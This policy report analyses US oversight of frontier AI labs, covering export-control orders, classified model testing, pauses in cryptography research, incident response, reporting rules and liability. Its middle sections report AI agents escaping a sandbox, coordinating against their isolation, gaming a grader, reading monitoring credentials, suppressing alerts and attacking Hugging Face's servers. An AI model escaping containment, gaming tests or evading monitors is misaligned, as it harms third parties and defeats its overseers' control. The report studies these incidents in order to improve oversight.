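The company complied but objected to how the government had acted. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders could not judge whether the jailbreak that Anthropic blamed for the order was serious enough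 to justify it.

Before it lifted the controls on 30 June, the department authorised release to specific trusted partners, Mayer Brown reports.

Export control's one real advantage is speed. A single letter stopped two models within hours. But it restricts access by nationality rather than by how dangerous a person is. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using the models while a British hospital could not. The terms also barred staff of the UK AI Security Institute, who were among the people best able to assess how serious the problem was.

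The order also gave other labs a reason to prepare for similar ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A lab with such controls could comply without shutting down for everybody, but it would have to collect identity documents from millions of customers for an order that may never come.

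### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes an executive order on testing advanced models that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. The order required the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

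A White House official said the framework was "complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials met industry staff to go through it. Three people told Axios that officials planned to give the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. In September, CBS News still described the framework as hidden.

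The framework is voluntary and gives the government a 30-day preview of a model before release. The Next Web argues that the preview, the secret benchmarks and the undisclosed thresholds together create a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. That description is fair if companies face consequences for refusing, and after June every lab knew that the Commerce Department could stop a release with a letter.

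There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published set of realistic attacks would help attackers, and labs could train their models to do well or badly on it. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure. The public could know the threshold, the deadline, the official who decides and the route for an appeal without learning anything useful about hacking. The nuclear regulator already publishes its rule while restricting access to the threat description.

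The NSA director's control over the results creates a more practical problem, because a lab can fix a danger only if it knows roughly what the testers found. If the NSA tells the lab only that its model performed too well, the lab can delay the release but can't easily make the model safer. The framework therefore needs cleared staff at each lab who can read the findings, and a rule that these staff receive the findings within days.

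The balance among the agencies has also shifted toward the NSA. Defense One (2026) describes it as taking a central role in the new framework, and its officials have spoken publicly about dealing with the leading developers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. The NSA knows much more about hacking than CAISI, but CAISI had been the main source of official results that outsiders could read. The government could have moved the tests to the NSA and still published unclassified findings.

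### The pause in code-breaking research

The government has also intervened in research that no lab had released. Encryption protects bank payments, messages and software updates with mathematical problems that are supposedly too hard to solve. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing on such problems much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

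VandeHei, who runs Axios, reported that the administration then asked the labs to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. He did not know whether all the labs had complied. Reuters reported pauses at all three, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

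On 8 December, the NSA told Lotz that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". This does not directly contradict the reports, since an agency could ask for a halt in one field and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

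The evidence for some kind of request is fairly strong. Several news organisations reported it separately, though they may have shared sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on a podcast that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about who sees such work and when. It is much less certain how far the NSA's influence extends beyond cryptography. VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but names neither the models nor a source for the claim.

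The pause had a defensible purpose, because every month in which nobody can use a weakness gives defenders time to replace the old systems. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, listed among the NSA's announcements, and the NSA urged organisations to move at once to newer encryption. According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said these posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

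According to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), independent experts and large companies argue that controls on the research would harm national security. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up most of the American lead in this field, and defenders lost the researchers best placed to tell them which systems to replace first.

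Those objections are much stronger against a long halt than a short one. Computer security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a weakness a few weeks before publishing it. But a halt with no end date stops researchers from finding problems as well as from revealing them.

The NSA was also considering a requirement that it see significant code-breaking results first, Reuters reported. That would put the agency in an awkward position, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a weakness helps it break codes only until someone fixes it. If the NSA sees results first, another body, such as NIST, which writes the civilian encryption standards, should see them soon after.

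Existing law probably does not allow the government to impose these rules on unwilling labs. Under the executive order that governs most secrets, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Nuclear weapons design is an exception because Congress passed a special law for it. It is not obvious that officials could classify a theorem that a private lab's model proved in work the lab funded itself. In 1981 a panel that included the NSA's general counsel recommended a voluntary system in which academics would send the agency cryptography papers before publishing them. Something similar could work for a few labs, if the agency had to reply by a fixed date.

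### Who should be able to block a release

On paper, American labs still decide what to release. Congress could keep that arrangement, require the government to test the most capable models without letting it block their release, or require a licence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed versions of the last two options. Their 2023 framework called for an independent licensing body. Their 2025 bill would instead require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a model, and fine those that did not at least $1 million a day.

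| | Company discretion | Mandatory testing, no veto | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | The lab | The lab, knowing the state's results | The state |
| If the testers are late | The lab can release anyway | The lab can release after a deadline | The model waits |
| If the testers find a grave danger | The lab may ignore it quietly | The lab may ignore it, but has to answer for it | The state refuses or sets conditions |
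| Most likely failure | Rivals push a lab into releasing too early | A reckless lab goes ahead | Officials hold back harmless models |

Project Glasswing is the best argument for letting companies decide. Anthropic gave up income without a legal order, and it knew the model better than any official did. But the next lab to reach the same capability might be short of money or about to lose customers to a rival. It might also want to publish its weights, and the Commerce Department could not recall them by letter afterward.

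Licensing handles that case best but applies the same friction to every model. People blame officials for the dangerous model they approved and rarely for the useful one they delayed, so officials have good reason to be slow. A rough calculation helps to show when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose that holding a model for 30 days costs the lab and its customers $500 million, that testing has a 50 percent chance of catching a catastrophic danger, and that the catastrophe would cost $40 billion. The hold pays for itself if the chance that the model is that dangerous exceeds 2.5 percent, because

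0.025 × 0.5 × $40 billion = $500 million

A routine model update probably falls well below that figure, and a model with a large jump in hacking ability may exceed it. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate why a threshold matters more than the length of the review. They also support a lower threshold for models with published weights, since the state can't withdraw the weights later to limit the damage.

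Mandatory testing without a state veto over release provides most of the information that testing with a veto would, with fewer drawbacks. A lab that released a model after a written warning would have trouble defending itself in court, which would deter most companies. The legal risk would not stop a desperate lab, or one whose owners expected the harm to fall on strangers who could never prove its source.

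The most workable combination is mandatory testing above a threshold, with a fixed deadline, and a narrow emergency power to block a release. One named official should hold that power and give the lab written reasons that its cleared staff can read. The block should expire after perhaps 30 days unless a judge with access to the secret evidence extends it. The decision to block should depend on what the model can do and which safeguards it lacks, not on the nationality of its users. If this power had existed in June, the government could have stopped the two models just as quickly, but it would have had to give the lab its reasons.

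Under this arrangement, labs would be responsible for tests that need no classified knowledge, and the state would set a minimum standard for those tests. Cleared staff from the labs and the state would be responsible for tests that need classified knowledge. Only the state could force a lab to hold back a model, but a lab could be more cautious than the state required.

A power over releases would still not cover the code-breaking dispute, because the labs were doing that research internally. A lab may use a model for months before selling it, and during that time a spy can steal the model or it can escape. The duty to test should therefore begin when a lab starts to rely on a model for its own work. For research, it would be enough in most cases to require labs to notify the government of results in a short public list of fields, and to let the government request a brief delay before publication.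 Congress would have to write the list, because the agencies that want the results have an interest in making it long.

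## Responding to a theft, a breach or an escaped AI system

The federal government has had a written division of labour for serious cyber incidents since July 2016, when President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). The directive assumes that the company asking for help is the victim, which suits the theft of model weights fairly well but works badly when a lab's own model escapes and attacks somebody else, as happened in July 2026.

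PPD-41 splits the federal work into three jobs that run at the same time. The FBI leads the investigation, gathering evidence, identifying the attackers and trying to stop them. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the victim repair the damage and warns other possible targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence combines what the intelligence agencies know. The victim runs its own recovery and deals with its customers.

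The agencies form a joint coordination group for an incident likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety. The group can include the victim and the department responsible for its sector. The first agency to hear of an incident has to alert the others, so in principle a company needs to make only one call. The directive gives the agencies no new power over the company. They need its consent or a court's permission to search its machines, and they generally let it decide when to tell other companies and the public.

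### What only the state may do

A lab can remove an intruder from its own network, but it has few lawful ways to pursue one beyond it. The FBI can get a warrant to seize a server that received stolen files. Prosecutors can charge the hackers, the Treasury can freeze their assets, and diplomats can confront the hackers' government. Cyber Command can attack the hackers' own systems.

These measures differ in speed and effect. Charges seldom lead to a trial, because hostile states don't hand over their own hackers. Sanctions hurt a company that sells abroad much more than they hurt an intelligence service. Disrupting the hackers' equipment is often the quickest measure. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had deleted malicious software from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers were using to hide their location. A private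 company would have broken the law by doing the same.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It has an exception for the lawful work of police and intelligence agencies but none for victims. The 2015 information-sharing law lets companies defend their own networks, but not by breaking into or damaging other people's. A bill first introduced in 2017 would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, but Congress never passed it.

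Lifting the ban on hacking back would be risky, even though stolen weights may sit on a rented server for only a few hours and the lab has skilled hackers of its own. Thieves often work through machines they have taken over from someone else, so the lab might wreck a hospital's server. A foreign government could mistake the lab's attack for an American military one. The lab might also ruin an intelligence operation that was watching the same server, and it would probably give the job to AI agents, which have already strayed into the wrong networks. It would be better to speed up the official response by preparing it beforehand, with an FBI agent who already knows the lab and a warrant application that needs only the details filled in.

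### An invented theft, from the first alert to the first week

Suppose a lab's best model takes up two terabytes and runs on machines rented from a cloud provider. A foreign intelligence service has taken over an engineer's account and is sending the weights out at 100 megabits per second, slowly enough to hide among the answers going to customers. At that speed a full copy takes about 44 hours. An alert reaches the lab's analyst at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, ten hours after the copying started. By then the thief has 450 gigabytes, or 23 percent of the model.

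| Time after the alert | Who knows what | Who decides | What a missing agreement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The lab sees too much data leaving one server, and the cloud provider sees where it goes | The lab's analyst on duty cuts the connection | Three hours spent finding an executive gives the thief another 135 gigabytes |
| Hours 1 to 6 | The provider has the network records, and the lab knows which files were exposed | The lab orders copies of the machines before anyone rebuilds them | Lawyers argue over access while the provider's systems delete old records |
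| Hours 6 to 24 | The lab can identify its stolen files, and the FBI can find out who rents the receiving server | The FBI applies for a warrant and a judge approves it | If the lab debates for a day whether to call, the thief moves the files |
| Days 2 and 3 | The NSA may recognise the attackers and know their other methods | The agencies decide what to share | With nobody cleared, the lab waits for a sanitised version and may miss a second way in |
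| Days 4 to 7 | The lab knows what the stolen part could do, and the state has the best idea of who has it | The White House chooses a response, and the lab informs its customers | Officials must first settle which department leads |

The decision in the first hour matters most, so the lab should make it, not the FBI. Watching the intruder for another day would give them 77 percent of the model. The lab's analyst therefore needs written authority to cut off a server without asking anyone. This authority is easy to grant because cutting off one server does the lab little harm, even if the alert is false.

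Seizing the server that received the stolen weights is the only realistic chance of recovering them. If the server is in the United States, the FBI can require the hosting company to preserve its records while a judge considers the warrant. If it is abroad, the FBI needs help from the local police, or the intelligence agencies have to act secretly. Either way, the FBI needs a list of digital fingerprints to recognise the weights, which the lab can prepare long before any theft.

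Public disclosure can make it harder to catch the thieves. A publicly traded company must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and only the Attorney General can allow a delay, on grounds of national security or public safety. A lab that is publicly traded, or has a publicly traded parent, therefore has to raise the matter with the Justice Department in the first day or two, or its announcement may prompt the thieves to move.

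The last row of the table shows a gap in PPD-41. Under the directive, the victim's sector agency should join the response, but AI has no sector of its own. Officials can't easily decide which agency should fill that role, or get to know a lab's staff, in the middle of a crisis. After a national exercise, CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) concluded that established relationships were key to good coordination. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked response playbooks for AI incidents third for cost-effectiveness among all the projects they assessed. A playbook for this scenario would be short, since most of the delays shown in the table come from five or six questions that nobody had answered beforehand.

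### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran copies of the models as agents, each working through a task with software tools. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access.

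The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that served the sandbox. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, using passwords that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the exercises were impossible, and the agents had already found a way to fake the answers. The evidence suggests they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they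 could fool it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software that served the sandbox. The responders took the software offline, rebuilt it with some of the flaws fixed and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood what the message board meant.

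Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run entirely by AI agents. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked it because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Labs could avoid this problem by approving incident responders in advance, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access afterwards.

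On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged strange activity, and responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders to an escape should therefore have a way to talk and work that doesn't depend on the network under attack.

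On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the passwords, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the gap between the break-in and the confirmation at roughly ten days. Almost all of that delay came before OpenAI knew, and it told Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence.

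Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. OpenAI has since promised closer monitoring and clearer rules on who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

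The government's part was small and scattered. Hugging Face's chief executive said OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*) could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Policy specialists signed a letter about the incident, dated 30 July and posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026). They copied it to the many offices that might have been responsible for responding: the Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the National Cyber Director. California officials decided that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, though the state sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

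### When the lab is the source of the harm

PPD-41 lets the affected company decide when to tell others. This makes sense when the company is the victim, but when its own model did the damage, the same rule lets it decide when its victims find out. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. A lab in this position should have to notify the victim as soon as it has credible evidence, and an agency that already knows should be free to notify the victim itself if the lab delays.

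The usual roles in tracing an attack also change, because OpenAI could identify its own agents from its records. Hugging Face had none of those records and did not know which model was involved. If agents' traffic carried a mark identifying their operator, a victim could call the right lab within minutes. GovAI recommends more reliable attribution of this kind. A mark won't help if the agent removes it, so the government should also keep a list of people at each lab whom a victim can reach at any hour.

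The lab is still responsible for containment, because only its staff can switch the model off and secure its weights. But after a serious escape, somebody outside the lab should have to agree that the repairs are good enough before testing resumes. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it discovered that agents had taken administrator control, and Hugging Face carried much of the risk of that decision without knowing about it.

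The lab also holds most of the evidence about its own mistakes. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded its own response from the review and kept the right to remove non-public information. METR reports that no unexplained redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it considers the arrangement a good precedent. But OpenAI is the only source for the public account of who saw which alert and why the tests continued. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. That board can subpoena evidence, and the law bars the use of its findings on the cause in lawsuits for damages.

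Punishment is the least settled part of the response. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, and Fischer and Presta point out that an agent acting on its own may do things nobody at the lab intended. Prosecutors would struggle to bring a hacking charge, so for now a careless lab mainly faces civil lawsuits and action by regulators.

### What a lab has to report, and how soon

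No federal law clearly requires a lab to report an escape, and existing rules mostly cover other kinds of incident. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* adds that labs have no federal duty to report on internal models at all, and both models in the attack were being tested internally.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Does it cover stolen weights or an escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
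| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (federal) | Passed in 2022, but needs a final rule from CISA | Proposed: 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Theft probably. An escape would mostly be for the victim to report |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Theft only if someone is hurt. Escapes rarely |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same definition as California |
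| AI Act (European Union) | In force | "Without undue delay" | Theft probably. Escapes disputed |

CISA proposed the federal rule in April 2024 and put off the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. CISA also delayed its town halls on incident reporting because of a government shutdown, according to a headline in PubKGroup's *CISA’s Communications Guidance*. An undated guide from the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions describes the deadlines as proposed. A lab should check whether the rule is final, and whether its definitions include AI developers, before it relies on the table.

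California's definition of a reportable incident leaves out most of what happened in July. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They consider the higher risk the hardest condition to prove for the Hugging Face breach. Their larger complaint is that a lab has to report an event only if it already knows how serious the event was, although finding that out is the purpose of the report.

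The European rule is broader but vague. The law defines a serious incident mainly by injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and serious damage to property. The Commission has advised that the definition includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, companies have five days to make a first report of a serious breach, including the theft of model weights. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and began an inquiry, according to Fischer and Presta. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month.

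All of these deadlines start when the lab discovers the incident, so they don't address slow detection. In another case, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour rule would have shortened that delay of more than two months by a few days at most.

Requiring companies to report near-misses would do more. If OpenAI had been required to report compromises within 72 hours, its report on the one it found on 5 July would have been due on 8 July, more than two days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. No agency could probably have read the report and intervened that quickly. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had been doing, and that might have helped the company's leaders understand the message board in time.

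Federal officials have started to collect incident reports. After Anthropic disclosed in October that a test model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website, the Super Intelligence Force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. The reporting system that Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is building will cover jailbreaks as well as breaches and hacks. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority, so a lab that doesn't report an incident breaks no law, but that the Force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

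On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that defines these events more usefully than the state laws do. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a control incident happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the lab is harmed, but not if an outside attacker was directing the agent. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies ask labs to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter and find the root cause before they restart.

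Michael's system was still in development in mid-November, and where its reports go next still has to be settled. Labs would report to a Pentagon official, but under PPD-41 the FBI and CISA respond to incidents at private companies. Unless the system forwards each report to them at once, they will hear about it late.

### Will companies hide what they have to report?

A candid incident report sets out what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information would be as valuable to plaintiffs and prosecutors as to engineers. The company's lawyers may therefore advise staff to write as little as possible, or not to investigate closely. Arnold and Llerena identify a similar problem in rules that require a report only after a risk assessment, because a company can avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment or none.

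Some companies hide incidents even when the law requires disclosure. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000, treated the payment as a reward for finding a security flaw and did not disclose the theft for a year. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

But voluntary reporting has the same problem in a worse form, since companies that report incidents attract scrutiny that silent ones escape. Companies are more tempted to stay silent when nobody else can see the incident. Hugging Face had published its disclosure before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. People outside a lab may never learn of a near-miss, or of a theft of weights by a careful intelligence service.

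Suppose that reporting a near-miss costs a lab $20 million in legal work, delays and bad publicity, while hiding one costs $200 million if it comes out. A lab that cares only about money will report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 10 percent. Doubling the penalty for hiding lowers that threshold to 5 percent. Keeping the original penalty but protecting the lab so that a report costs only $5 million lowers it to 2.5 percent. Protecting employees who speak up, as SB 53 does, also encourages labs to report, because it makes exposure more likely.

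Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, reported that in November the Force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for twelve months for companies that report critical incidents. This is only advice, and it doesn't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 offers a stronger design. Regulators may not punish a company using information obtained solely from its report, and nobody can use the report as evidence in court. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to the Justice Department. A similar rule for AI labs should protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that a victim such as Hugging Face could still sue using the lab's logs and emails.

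## Paying for security, compelling it and limiting the state

Legal protection for reports makes a lab more likely to admit a failure, but it doesn't fund better defences. The hypothetical lab described earlier would spend only an extra $347 million on security, although $1,314 million would be best for society. To close that gap, a government can offer money, attach conditions to its purchases, write binding rules, or let courts make the lab pay for the harm it causes.

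### Subsidies and shared facilities

Subsidies are the least coercive option, but they are poor value for everyday security work. If the government matched the hypothetical lab's spending dollar for dollar, the total would rise only to about $532 million. Reaching $1,314 million would take a 90% subsidy, nearly $1.2 billion, and some of that would pay for things the lab would have bought anyway. The lab would also be tempted to relabel ordinary computing costs as security.

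Grants make more sense for projects that protect nothing until they are complete, such as an isolated data centre, because a modest sum can persuade a lab to build one. The state can go further by owning sites that several labs share. It can then see what it has paid for, and smaller labs get protection they could not afford alone. But the state also decides which labs may use the sites.

Federal funding can also lead to federal ownership. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, chip makers received grants on condition that they did not expand advanced production in China. In August 2025 the Trump administration used money already set aside for Intel to acquire about a tenth of the company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the Intel stake an interesting precedent and notes that Trump has since shown interest in public stakes in the leading labs.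 If the government offers a lab a subsidised data centre, the lab's lawyers will consider whether it might later seek a stake.

Little of the current funding is for the labs' own defences. The June 2026 executive order directed the White House budget office to look for grants that could support using AI to find software flaws, according to Defense One. Such grants would help everyone who uses the software, but they would not specifically protect the machines that hold the model weights.

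### Purchase contracts

The government can refuse to buy from a lab that does not meet a stated security level. This requires no new regulator, and a lab that objects can decline the work.

The Pentagon's experience with its ordinary contractors suggests that enforcing such a condition takes years. From 2017 it required companies holding sensitive but unclassified information to follow 110 security controls, and it largely took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that the contractors it audited applied the controls inconsistently. That year the Pentagon announced that outside assessors would check compliance. The new requirement began to appear in contracts only in November 2025, and the Pentagon is phasing it in until 2028.

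Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who exposes the deceit receives a share of the money recovered. In 2025 Raytheon and the firm that had bought its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had neglected required security controls on defence contracts.

The government has little leverage as a customer when it accounts for a small share of a company's sales. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million, and by February 2026 the company's sales were running at about $14 billion a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its June national security directive mentions agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Protecting the copies on those networks is fairly easy. The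 original models stay on the companies' commercial systems, and a contract protects them only if the Pentagon imposes conditions on the whole company. The security framework that Congress ordered in December 2025 might impose such conditions.

### Designation and binding standards

The president could designate AI as critical infrastructure without waiting for Congress. Labs would then have a lead department, a council for meeting officials and a better claim to federal help. The designation would also settle which agency joins the FBI and CISA in responding to a theft. But it would not create a duty to defend anything, and if the sector included every company using AI, the problems of five or six labs would get little attention among those of thousands of other companies.

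Binding standards apply even to a lab that wants neither grants nor government contracts, and unlike lawsuits, they take effect before anyone has been harmed. They also ease competitive pressure, because a company can bear a cost that would ruin it alone if its rivals have to pay it too. The most serious objection to a purely American rule is that foreign rivals would not have to pay. That objection is weaker if a foreign rival's quickest way to catch up is to steal from an American lab.

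Standards also become outdated, and a company can comply with the text while remaining easy to steal from. A short rule that specifies the kind of attacker a lab must withstand, backed by test attacks, avoids the worst of these problems. But it needs an agency that can run the tests, and Congress has shown little sign of creating one. In September 2026 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

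### California's case against OpenAI

Liability needs no new agency, and it makes a lab pay for some of third parties' losses. The most important case so far is the one Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights the whole community shares. Neither is specific to AI. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". The older laws covered conduct that California's AI safety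 law missed, because that law did not require a report of the breach.

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had made only 27 of those incidents public. Bonta says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with already public material.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified, and he pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has tested the allegations, and some basic facts are in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's published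 account, its own responders found the stolen passwords and contacted Hugging Face.

The possible penalty depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000, too little to matter to OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a violation each time a misleading statement reached a Californian, a million such violations would bring the total to $5 billion. Courts have counted individual communications before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson on that basis for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

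The state also wants a court order that changes how OpenAI works, which may matter more than the money. A judge could require isolated networks, or outside approval before a test restarts. But judges have little experience designing such requirements, and they work slowly. For example, Californian local governments brought a public nuisance case over lead paint in 2000 and settled it in 2019.

Liability works best when the victim can find out who caused the harm. Hugging Face could find out because OpenAI kept records of its own agents and eventually checked them. The victims of a cyberattack that used stolen weights would probably never learn which lab the model came from. Suppose the invented lab had a one in ten chance of having to pay for everyone's losses after a theft. The amount it would be best off spending on security would rise from $347 million to about $516 million, still less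 than half of what would be best for society. At even odds it would rise to about $950 million, but nobody expects to trace half of all thefts.

A lawsuit also gives labs a reason to disclose less. Boone reports that Bonta's filing draws on OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and on its published research into how hard capable models are to supervise. Lawyers at another lab could reasonably conclude that it is legally safer not to publish such research.

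### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if the company meets a standard. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence against claims over data breaches. After the 2001 attacks, Congress limited the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism products to the amount of insurance that the government required them to carry.

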